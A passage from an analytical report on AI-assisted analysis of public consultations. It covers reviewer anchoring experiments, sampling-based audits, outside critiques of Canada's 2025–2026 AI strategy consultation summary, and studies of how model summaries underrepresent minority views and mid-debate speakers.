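The officials still liked the themes and appreciated that they came from the responses, not from what an analyst expected or hoped to find. One said that Consult "takes away the bias", and that people become less consistent as more of them share the work. This is plausible, since an official who has spent a year on clinic licensing will have some idea of what the public ought to say. But it is only an impression, and a model can also be biased. The officials also wanted to keep their influence over the list of themes, because they knew which decisions it had to inform.

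After checking the answers, the officials decided that they had changed the list of themes too much, because Consult's longer list seemed to cover many of the answers they had marked "Other". They thought they had spent most of their time on minor adjustments and advised other departments to trust Consult's themes more.

The evaluation doesn't record whether the missing points were lost when Consult condensed the long list or when the officials revised the short one. If Consult removed them, an official who left the short list unchanged would have lost them too.

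Starting from the long list is safer, and officials did so in the benefits consultation. Far fewer answers were left without a theme there than in Scotland, but the two consultations differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the longer list.

### Does seeing the software's answer change the reviewer's?

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect the labels people give to text. They recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about Covid-19 in New York. Five people read each of the 200 New York excerpts and chose from 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three people chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as a line of text, as the same text with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted in the form. The highlighted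 version is the closest to Consult's ticked boxes.

Without help, people chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions. All five people agreed on a suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the form highlighted it.

Showing people GPT-4's suggestions made it look far more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels people chose without help, and 0.79 against the labels they chose after seeing its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. A repeat with Llama, a model from Meta, gave scores of 0.44 and 0.79.

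The suggestions also changed which views would look common to someone who read only the totals. Without suggestions, people found "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, which made it the rarest of three personal motives in these New Yorkers' decisions about vaccination. With suggestions, people found it in 19, and it tied for second.

The suggestions did not save time either. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers when they had the suggestions.

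Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers and deliberately ambiguous material, and they acknowledge that experts may be harder to sway. The Scottish officials knew their policy area well. Some of the changed labels may also have been improvements, because a suggestion can point out something a reader overlooked.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports, a task with clear right answers. The researchers told participants that the figures came from AI, but had planted the errors themselves. Four of the seven tables used for scoring came with a wrong figure. Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the 43% they would have scored by accepting every figure.

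Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by applying the rules of the task. That low figure is probably due to one difficult table. Still, a reviewer has to apply a rule to decide whether "I wouldn't trust it with my kids" belongs under "Safety".

Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra work made them reject fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

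Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptics were more accurate than the enthusiasts because they let fewer errors through. This is a reason to have some sceptics among the reviewers, and to be careful with the Scottish officials' advice to trust Consult more.

### What this means for the scores

These experiments suggest that Consult scored higher in the three later audits than it would have under blind coding, because reviewers saw its themes first. When a reviewer left an answer unchanged, Consult may have been right or the reviewer may have accepted a plausible mistake, and the published figures don't show which.

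The human benchmark may be too high as well. In the benefits audit, pairs of reviewers started from the same ticked boxes, which would have drawn them towards the same answer. They might have agreed less if the boxes had been blank.

It is not known how much more likely officials are to agree with a label because the software suggested it. The Department for Transport's tool also scored higher when researchers corrected its labels than when they compared them with labels people had chosen without seeing the tool's, but the two tests mostly covered different questions. Before a department stops checking every answer because Consult scores 0.8, it should find out how much of that score comes from reviewers' readiness to agree.

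### People miss things without any help from AI

Blind coders also make errors, such as the advisers' 29 procedural mistakes in the 2024 trial. Reviewing the software's themes protects against some of these, because an answer the reviewer skips still has the themes Consult assigned, whereas a blind coder who skips one leaves it without any themes.

Tired coders also overlook things they would recognise if asked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled what short texts in several languages revealed about the speaker, such as being a vegetarian. In a routine batch of more than 10,000 texts, the labels they applied were nearly always right, but most labels were missing from many of the texts that should have had them, often around half. These figures come from texts where the labels were in dispute, so the coders probably did better overall. The model caught some of what they missed. To avoid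 anchoring, the project's coders recorded their own judgement before they saw the model's, and Consult could easily work in the same order.

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether human coding should be the standard. Three trained coders and five models separately applied a list of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. The coders agreed with each other much more than with the models. An education expert then compared human and model coding of the same messages without knowing which was which. When the expert had a preference, it was for the human coding in 265 cases and the model's in 250.

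For some codes, the coders agreed with each other, but the expert thought they had all applied the code too narrowly. Another expert might have sided with the coders. Still, agreement between two officials, even when they work blind, doesn't prove that they are right.

The choice of model made a big difference. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of the decided cases, a lead that could be due to chance, but preferred GPT-4o in only 40%. GPT-4o, which Consult was using in May 2025, gave no code to 41% of the messages, while the human coders left 2% uncoded. The officials who checked Consult saw a similar tendency, adding themes far more often than they removed them.

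### Checking everything or checking a sample

The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every answer but keep some human checks. Just over 2,000 responses to six open questions make about 12,000 answers if everyone answered every question. At 23 seconds each, checking them takes 77 hours, or about 13 hours for each of the six officials. The benefits audit involved about 105,000 checks, or about 550 hours at the median time per check. The total is higher in practice because slow checks raise the average.

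The water review had far less checking. The UK government reports that the checking took 22 hours, which would be enough for about 3,400 checks at the Scottish pace. Five open questions alone received more than 55,000 answers.

Most of the time saving probably comes from leaving answers unread, because correcting themes may not be much faster than assigning them. In the 2024 trial, the human coding took six hours, which is 36 seconds per answer if that was one adviser's time for 600 answers. The median Scottish check took 23 seconds, but the average must have been higher, since almost a quarter of the checks took a minute or more.

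Saving time is also the best argument for checking less. The Scottish officials said Consult got them to the results sooner and let them concentrate on what to do about the results, though Makinson and colleagues didn't measure how the officials used the time. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

In a full check, officials read every answer and can correct individual errors that a sample would miss. But when a team divides the answers, no single official sees them all. If eight people mention deaf patients and six officials share the work, each official may see only one or two of those eight answers and not notice the pattern.

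Carefully checking a sample of answers gives more accurate totals than hurriedly checking all of them, and takes less work. In the invented consultation with 10,500 answers about AI triage, the software put the share of people who wanted to stop the trial at 18%, while the audit put it at 29%. Checking every answer at 23 seconds each would take 67 hours. If hurried reviewers caught half of the errors, the total would rise to about 24%, and officials would have no way to tell from it that it was still too low.

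Alternatively, two people could code a random 500 answers blind. Users of the transport department's tool spent about 96 seconds per response when they reviewed its themes. At that pace, the coding would take 27 hours of staff time in total, plus time to settle disagreements. The sample alone would put the share at 28%, plus or minus four points. Combining it with the software's labels would put it at 29%, plus or minus three points. The software would still have missed the demand in about 1,260 of the other 10,000 answers, so an official who wanted to read everything under "Stop the trial" would need the team to improve the theme's description and rerun the mapping.

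The Department for Transport focuses its checking on the list of themes and makes it optional to check how responses are mapped to themes. It accepts some mapping errors because respondents choose whether to take part, so exact percentages matter less than the reasons people give. Focusing on the theme list is sensible, but the tool's accuracy varied so much between questions that a small mapping check should be compulsory for any question that matters to the decision.

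Some teams may prefer to check only the answers with low model confidence. Liu and colleagues found that this could work with some models. When Claude Opus 4.8's reported confidence in a code was at least 90%, human coders agreed with the code 83% of the time, compared with 17% at its lowest confidence. GPT-4o's reported confidence never exceeded 90%, so requiring more than 90% would have sent every answer to a person. Teams would have to test this approach for each model, and they would still need to check a random sample to find high-confidence mistakes.

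For major consultations, the UK government plans to replace the full check with a dashboard where officials can filter and search the answers. This helps officials who already suspect a problem. But officials who don't know that the list leaves out deaf patients have no reason to search for them, and are more likely to find mentions of them by reading a random sample of answers.

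## Canada's AI strategy consultation, re-read by outsiders

In October 2025, Canada's federal government gave the public a month to comment on its next national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry in charge, received more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions from over 11,300 participants. It used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers, and published a summary in February 2026. It also published the responses. Several outsiders reviewed the material and found places where the summary is milder or tidier than what people wrote, but nobody has shown whether the models or the officials were responsible.

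### What the government asked

The government grouped the 26 questions under eight "pillars", including research and talent, commercialisation, and security. Only three questions concerned safety and public trust, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026). That count is slightly low, because questions under other headings covered security risks and AI's biases. Still, most questions were about how Canada could have more AI and earn more from it. A person who wanted the government to slow down had to say so in an answer to a question about something else.

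The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed a Task Force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports. One member was Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company whose model the ministry then used in the analysis.

More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against the process. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the group behind the letter announced a boycott and set up its own "People's Consultation", and that the ministry's summary doesn't mention the controversy. The People's Consultation drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. However well the software worked, the official consultation's data doesn't include the views of people who boycotted it.

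### The pipeline and its 90%

ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes the ministry's method. A survey program called SimpleSurvey first picked out keywords, topics and sentiment. The ministry's own "classification pipeline" then used four models (Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash) to clean up the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. Human reviewers checked the results at several stages. The Task Force reports went through the same process.

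The models also wrote some of the summary. ISED acknowledges that it paraphrased parts of the pipeline's output and copied other parts directly, but it doesn't mark which passages are which. A model's phrasing could go straight into the document that the minister and the public read, whereas officials who use Consult, the British tool, have to write the report themselves.

ISED states that human review ensured "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents", but it doesn't define success. The figure could be the share of answers that received any category, the share of categories that a reviewer accepted, or the rate of agreement with people who coded the answers blind. If reviewers only judged the categories the models had assigned, a point that the models missed wouldn't count as a failure.

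A figure of 90% could be excellent or quite ordinary, depending on how it is defined. Human coders in the Department for Transport's tests agreed slightly more than 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions about themes. The sample size is also missing. If reviewers checked 100 answers and found 90 correct, the true rate could be between about 83% and 94%.

Even perfect sorting of the responses would not show that the summary is accurate, because the ministry gives no count for any view. Readers learn that "many" respondents warned of an AI bubble and that concerns about premature deployment were "widespread". *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, pointed out that nobody could tell who, or how many people, held the views in the summary.

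The ministry published figures on who the respondents were, but its short web page presents one of them misleadingly. According to the full summary, 35% of the 1,860 participants who named a sector worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity. The web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, repeats the 35% just below "More than 11,000 Canadians" and leaves out the 1,860. The 645 people who named that sector were under 6% of all participants.

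Outside research experts consulted by the ministry suggested including the Task Force reports in the analysis to help find minority opinions that mattered. Searching separately for rare points is a good idea, but this way of doing it probably works best for minority opinions that at least one of the 28 Task Force experts shared.

In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, gives the fullest list of what the ministry left out, asking for the prompts, the classification criteria, the thresholds, the procedure for human review and the reason it needed four models. That reason matters for accuracy. If all four models read the same answers, reviewers could have focused on the answers where the models disagreed. If each had a different job, only the human review checked for any one model's mistakes.

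Attard-Frost also objects that respondents couldn't opt out of having models process their answers, and that three of the four models came from American companies even though the ministry called the process "Canadian-centred". All of this is fair criticism of the disclosure, and anyone can verify it by reading the summary, but it isn't evidence that the models sorted the answers badly.

BetaKit later asked the minister's office how the ministry had weighted its classification. A spokesperson didn't comment on the weighting, but pointed to the summary and the published data and said the government was still working to engage under-represented groups and regions.

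### Counting words

There were no official counts, so BetaKit's journalists made their own for *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. They took four themes from the summary, used text-analysis software to help list keywords for each, and searched all the responses with a short program. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. By theme, the figures were 35% for economic growth, 32% for ethical harms, 27% for environmental harms and 21% for productivity. The most common family of words was "ethics", "ethical" and "ethically".

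BetaKit concluded that Canadians are as concerned about AI's harms as they are excited about its benefits. Keywords can't support that conclusion, because they show what an answer is about but not what the writer thinks of it. An answer like "Ethics rules are strangling our startups" would count towards harms, and "all this investment is a bubble" would count towards benefits.

Some of the words also came from the questions. One was about how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded", and many were about industry, companies or investment. Because the questionnaire focused heavily on the economy, a near tie may mean that people were thinking more about harms than benefits, but this is a guess that someone would need to check by reading the answers.

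The percentages are also odd. If the 35.6% combines growth and productivity, as it appears to, almost every entry that mentioned productivity also mentioned growth. By the same arithmetic, about nine in ten entries that mentioned the environment also mentioned ethical harms. Such overlap would be strange in short answers to separate questions, so an "entry" is probably one person's whole response.

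Participants answered fewer than six of the 26 questions on average. Many may have written little or nothing, while a smaller group wrote at length about everything. If so, the top two percentages mainly reflect how many people wrote long responses.

The ministry lists its findings in the order of the questionnaire's pillars, so AI adoption's second place doesn't show how much it mattered to respondents. BetaKit also suggested that productivity mattered less to people than the summary implies, citing that placement.

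### The experts disagreed more than the summary suggests

For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist uploaded all 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the results with the ministry's summary. Geist found that the experts had been blunt. They thought Canada was good at research and bad at putting it to use, and some blamed slow government procurement and funding decisions. The ministry's summary presented this advice as parallel priorities with few trade-offs.

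The most important difference was over regulation. Nearly all the experts agreed that people need to trust AI before they will use it. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad regulation would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. According to Geist, this dispute mostly disappeared from the summary, which presented trust as a shared goal.

One problem with using two chatbots to check the work of four language models is that they could all make the same kinds of mistake. The instructions also differed. Geist asked for disagreements, which a model will usually find when asked, whereas the ministry's pipeline looked for common themes.

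A reporter also read all 348 pages of the reports for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* and found that the experts largely agreed on the problems but sometimes proposed conflicting solutions. Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser at the ministry, read some of the reports and came to the same view.

It is less clear how far the summary hides this. ISED records that nearly all the reports called for reforms to turn research into products, that many contributors wanted the government to buy from Canadian AI companies, and that public bodies were risk-averse buyers. Geist's complaint that the summary doesn't engage with procurement is therefore too strong. But the summary leaves out the arguments, such as the view that grants do harm by sheltering companies from the market.

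Doyin Adeyemi, a student on the Task Force, asked for "no go areas" for high-risk AI, modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The closest thing in the ministry's account of the experts' views on safety is support for "streamlined regulatory frameworks that include tiered risk assessments". The ministry had to leave things out to cut 348 pages to about three, but a reader of its summary wouldn't know that any expert had wanted to ban some uses of AI outright.

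### Where the calls for regulation went

Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared the summary's account of the public's answers with its conclusions. In the answers, respondents call for "meaningful regulation", strict regulation of generative AI with penalties for companies that don't comply, and strict liability laws. In the conclusions, Scassa found only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined regulatory frameworks. The ministry also reports in the conclusions a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, with support from certification, audits and AI literacy programmes. Scassa calls this a rather convenient consensus around where the government was probably heading anyway.

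This is the best evidence of softening in the Canadian case, because anyone can check it against the text. It is accurate, with two exceptions. The conclusions mention strict liability laws in a sentence on security. A list of key themes on the summary's fourth page also includes "risk-based regulation", so a minister who read only the opening would still have seen the demand.

The summary's pages on AI adoption report that respondents wanted "regulatory clarity," so the phrase isn't a watered-down paraphrase. But it was the mildest of several phrases available to whoever wrote the conclusions, whether a person or a model.

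The other phrase, "streamlined regulation", is more troubling because it doesn't appear anywhere in the ministry's account of the public's answers. It comes from the Task Force reports, where experts wanted it to bring research to market. In the conclusions, the ministry attributes it to "participants", which most readers would take to mean the public, so a wish of some of the 28 experts now looks like the view of 11,300 people. This is reweighting, even though the summary contains no numbers. ISED does caution that the conclusions combine both sources and don't give a "granular view" of either.

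Still, the ministry acknowledged the public's doubts. It describes respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism, and writes that "skepticism runs deep" about the plan to build up Canadian AI companies. Attard-Frost accuses the ministry of flattening the differences into a "false consensus", but also complains that the summary is full of conflicting recommendations. The second complaint is more accurate. The summary includes both sides of most arguments, but the ministry never indicates how common each side was or how it would choose between them.

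The published documents don't show where the softening came from. The models may have produced bland text, or officials may have asked for it in the prompts or edited it in afterwards. Scassa points out that people spin results all the time without AI. The officials also had a motive, since Solomon had started the process by remarking that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation (Geist, 2026, *AI for All, Details to Follow*).

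The ministry could settle much of this by publishing the pipeline's raw text beside the final version. If the raw text had "strict regulation" where the conclusions have "regulatory clarity", editors softened the wording.

At least one gap clearly came from a human decision. The ministry, ISED, received almost 300 extra letters and policy papers that didn't follow the questionnaire. It summarised those from businesses, government bodies and non-government organisations, but not those from individuals and academics, and gave no reason.

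### Did the models favour their makers?

No published evidence shows that the models favoured their makers' interests in this consultation, and none of the critics claims to have any. Attard-Frost objects to the American models because of privacy and sovereignty, not because of how they processed the answers.

Cohere's position is the most awkward. Its model, Command A, helped analyse the responses, its chief AI officer, Pineau, sat on the Task Force, and the government later promoted the company as a national champion. In the report to the Task Force, Pineau urged the government to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" on AI. The government would have been wiser to analyse that sentiment with other companies' models, although the conflict of interest doesn't show that Command A misread any answers.

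The summary is weak evidence that the models did not simply leave out criticism of AI. It contains warnings about "overhyped technologies like generative AI", the exploitation of creative industries and the environmental damage from data centres. The models could still have made the criticism look milder or rarer than it was, and nobody could tell without counts.

The softening on regulation doesn't help to identify a cause either, because milder wording suits AI companies and the minister equally. The test for slant described earlier requires each model's labels for the same answers. If the ministry ran all four models on the same material, it already has most of what it needs to check, for example, whether GPT-5 nano missed more complaints about OpenAI than the other three did.

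### What a proper audit would do

The responses are public, so an audit could begin now. The catalogue record for the dataset (ISED, 2026) dates its publication to 2 February 2026, though Geist wrote at the time that the government had posted only the expert reports. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of the summary with human coding of the responses.

The questions received an average of about 2,500 answers each. Auditors could draw 400 random answers to each of the three questions on safety and trust, and have two people code them separately without seeing the ministry's summary. The coders would record whether each person wanted binding rules, voluntary standards, fewer rules or none of these. A sample of that size would estimate the share holding each position to within about five percentage points. The coders would also list the points people made,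 and someone else could compare that list with the summary to find points it left out or softened.

At the pace assumed earlier for blind coding, this would take two coders about 64 hours in total, or more if the answers are long. A university class could do it in a week.

The auditors would have to decide how to treat organisations that speak for many people. OpenMedia's *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*, for example, draws on 3,020 responses to the campaign group's own survey. It is one response to the consultation, and counting it as 3,020 would bring back the problem of mailing lists. The simplest solution is to report individuals and organisations separately.

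Checking the 90% claim would be harder, because the auditors would also need the categories the models assigned. The catalogue describes the dataset only as qualitative input from the public.

Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, simulated public opinion on the strategy instead of using the consultation responses. They had an OpenAI model play 3,200 adults, with backgrounds taken from a survey of adult skills, and rate 20 of the government's policies. In the simulation, 99.5% of the ratings for support were in the upper half of the scale. The researchers warn that these are not estimates of what Canadians think, so they can't replace reading the responses people sent in.

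### From the summary to the strategy

The government released the strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. In the foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon describes it as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". This table follows five subjects from the ministry's own account of the public's answers to the final plan:

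| Subject | The public's answers, as summarised | Conclusions of the summary | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties | "Regulatory clarity", certification, audits | New privacy and online safety laws, certification, no general AI law |
| Liability | Strict liability laws | Strict liability laws | No commitment |
| Creative work | Opt-in consent, fair compensation | Protection of Canadian intellectual property | $50 million to help creators use AI |
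| Energy and water | Measures to limit data centres' use of both | Renewable energy for computing | Clean energy and environmental standards for new data centres |
| Pace | Caution, and warnings about hype | Move beyond pilots, put sustainable growth before hype | 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 |

The demand from creators changed the most. They wanted a say in whether companies could use their work, but the strategy offers them a programme to help them use AI. Excess Copyright's *Canada's AI Supposed Strategy* (2026), a post on a copyright law blog, notes that the strategy doesn't mention copyright. The government may have left it out deliberately, rather than because creators' views were lost. Geist, who is otherwise critical of the strategy, praises the government for not introducing new licensing requirements.

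The demand for strict liability is a counterexample. The models, reviewers and editors all kept it, and it appeared in the conclusions, but the government still didn't take it up, because ministers can reject a demand even when the summary reports it accurately.

Critics mostly fault the strategy for its lack of binding rules. Scassa said in National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* that the government plainly does not intend to introduce a broad law on AI risk. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic that took part in the consultation, was more positive. It found many of its positions reflected in the strategy but called it "legally thin".

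In *Canada’s AI strategy reads like old news*, Wong found that about $2.1 billion of the strategy's $2.3 billion goes to pillars other than protecting and empowering Canadians. Spending is a poor measure of priorities here, though, since a strict privacy law costs the government far less than a supercomputer.

Geist sees a "disconnect between what it actually heard and what it reported". The table supports this claim on creators and regulation, although its second column is the ministry's own AI-assisted account. A poll is a better guide than either document to how many Canadians want rules. In an August 2025 Leger survey cited by CityNews, 85% of respondents thought governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. The promised privacy and online safety laws may satisfy some of them.

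The government has also put off part of the question. In July 2026, ISED opened a two-month consultation, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content and tracking serious incidents.

### How governments handled comments on AI without it

It would be unfair to blame language models for everything that got lost in Canada, because governments were ignoring comments on AI before they had software to read them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined consultations on AI policy in Australia, Colombia and the United States in 2023 and 2024. As far as the study shows, people handled the comments in all three. The numbers were small:

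| Country | Subject | Comments | What the government showed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI | 510 | A report on what it had heard, with planned measures |
| United States | AI models that anyone can download | 326 | A statement that it had asked for comments |
| Colombia | A roadmap for ethical AI | 73 | A claim that comments had improved the roadmap |

Aaronson and Moreno placed each government on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. All three had informed and consulted the public and acknowledged the comments. Aaronson and Moreno rated none of them "responsive", because they found that none had really changed its policies as a result.

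That is a harsh verdict on Australia, which linked public concerns to specific measures and set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. The study also covers what governments did with comments, not how accurately they summarised them, so it can't show whether Canadian officials would have written a better summary by hand.

To its credit, Canada published the comments it received this time, and the outside checks would have been much harder without them. Aaronson and Moreno, who chose countries that publish such comments, had named Canada as one that doesn't, for privacy reasons.

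Colombia is the best evidence that the number of responses isn't the main obstacle. Its science ministry received 73, which one official could read in a day or two. It published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. When the researchers asked what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed them carefully and incorporated the relevant ones, but the roadmap doesn't identify any change that came from them.

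## Experiments on whose views survive a model's summary

Critics of Canada's summary could show that it was milder than some of the answers, but not whether a model had made it milder. Researchers can test a model's effect by collecting opinions themselves, giving them to the model under controlled conditions and measuring what the summary keeps. In two large experiments like this, summaries covered people with unusual opinions and politicians who spoke in the middle of a debate less accurately than others. Both experiments tested prose summaries, whereas Consult sorts answers into themes and counts them, so only some of the results apply to it.

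### A thousand opinions in one summary

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 3,000 Americans to write down their opinion on one of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs, tipping and how AI changes people's lives. Language models then wrote summaries, each covering 10 to 300 opinions on a single question.

Another 4,500 people judged some of the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then read a summary and rated from 1 to 5 how well it represented that opinion. They also rated how informative, neutral and suitable for making policy the summary was. The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. The model could then score every summary against every opinion that had gone into it, which would have required about 700,000 ratings from people.

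The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, and one point on the five-point scale equals 0.125. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-5 Mini had the highest average at 0.62 (about 4.0 out of 5), and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model from Alibaba, had the lowest at 0.55 (about 3.4). Models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek scored in between. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

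To see how well the summaries represented minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and had the models summarise each set. They defined a minority in two ways. Respondents said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and software grouped the opinions by stance or topic and picked out the 10% in each group that were least like their neighbours in meaning.

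This table shows how much lower the minority's representativeness scores were:

| Definition of minority | Tariffs | How AI changes life |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who thought most people disagreed with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

Every model scored lower for people who saw themselves as a minority, and most scored lower for unusual opinions. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. The largest gap, 0.08, is about 0.6 points out of 5, roughly the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models. The other gaps are closer to 0.2 or 0.3 points.

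The groups picked out by the two definitions overlap by less than 10%. One respondent thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Hardly anyone else wrote this, but the respondent didn't feel part of a minority. Another felt alone in wanting more data before judging the tariffs, although many people had written something similar. The researchers suggest that people who feel isolated write less confidently, which makes their opinions easier to overlook. In the invented consultation on AI triage, the deaf man's son would belong to the group with unusual content, and his answer shows no hesitation.

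A lower score from people with a minority view doesn't necessarily mean the summary is unfair. If 3% of people hold a view and the summary gives it one sentence out of 30, they will probably feel less well represented than the majority, even though the proportions are right. But in a consultation, where a rare reason is supposed to count as much as a common one, officials should still worry about the gap.

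A bigger problem is the automatic judge. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. The judge may also have given unusual opinions low scores because its training data contained few like them, and the check with random groups would not reveal this. This objection applies less to the finding about people who saw themselves as a minority, since many of their opinions were ordinary.

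### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested whether models treat politicians equally. They took 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, and had five models summarise each debate in several ways. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small ones, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3.

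Cunningham and colleagues give only the summary to another model, Qwen3, which writes down everything the summary attributes to a particular speaker. Software then compares this reconstruction with the original speech and scores how closely the meanings match. Recall is low if much of the speech is missing, and precision is low if the summary attributes things to speakers that they didn't say. The researchers call it *inclusion bias* when recall is lower for one group of speakers than for another, and *hallucination bias* when precision is. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

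Comparing the summary with the whole debate would be simpler than comparing it speaker by speaker, but it can miss serious errors. In an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts, the simpler method gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped the positions of a supporter and an opponent, and 0.62 to a fair paraphrase. The speaker-by-speaker method gave the swapped version 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

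When the models summarised a whole debate in one step, speaking order mattered a great deal. The table shows the scores that Cunningham and colleagues' published regression predicts for the first, middle and last speakers. The two-level method is one of the remedies they tried.

| Model | One step: first, middle, last | Two-level: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
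| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, a speaker in the middle of the debate scored less than half as much as the first speaker. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the middle speakers. GPT-5's scores were much more even across speakers, which suggests that better models may reduce the problem.

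#### Which remedies worked

Telling models to give equal attention to all speakers, the easiest remedy, did not significantly change the effect of speaking order in any of them, and GPT-5's summaries became less accurate.

The two-level method worked better, reducing the effect of speaking order in all five models. In this method, the model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals and a few quotations. It then summarises the material under each heading across all the speeches and combines these summaries into a final one.

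Some of that improvement came from giving the first speakers worse coverage. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker's score fell by 0.09, the middle speaker's rose by 0.03 and the last speaker's stayed the same. Coverage is more equal, but it isn't clear that a reader would learn more from the summary.

Splitting the task up is not enough by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a one-level version, which summarises each speech separately and then combines those summaries directly into the final one. This strengthened the advantage of speaking late in Phi-4 and Gemma 3, so the way the summaries are combined matters as well as the size of the pieces.

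Other researchers have tried to protect minority views by controlling what the model reads or what it does first. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes giving the model a balanced selection of opinions, because models tend to give too much weight to the majority. In a consultation, this could make a view held by 2% of respondents look as common as one held by 60%. Another approach is to have the model work out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models but is less reliable in smaller ones.

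#### Language and party

Speakers of less widely used languages also had lower scores, though speaking order mattered more. The gap remained when Cunningham and colleagues used official English translations, which they had expected to close it. The translations may have lost some of the meaning before the models summarized them. The software that compares texts may also be worse at these languages, so the gap is weak evidence of bias in the summaries themselves.

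The Claude models' summaries covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Phi-4's did too, but only with the methods that treated early and late speakers more equally, because its one-step summaries left out too many speakers for any party difference to show. The difference was mainly in recall, so the summaries left out more of what the other parties said but did not misquote them more. The analysis adjusts for when people spoke, but not for how long or how clearly they spoke. If left-of-centre politicians made more concrete proposals, for example, a fair summary might include more of what they said.

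The whole measure is also stricter than a consultation needs. It counts a speaker as lost if their argument appears under someone else's name, but an official reading a summary of about 10,000 anonymous answers needs the argument and usually not the name. Inclusion bias matters most for consultations when the missing speaker was the only one to make a point.

### What models write when nobody gives them the comments

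Models may also favour certain kinds of argument, whoever makes them. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, looked for this tendency in US rulemaking, where federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite the public to comment. They collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026. For 558 proposals, they asked models how the rule should change and compared the answers with what people had written. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.

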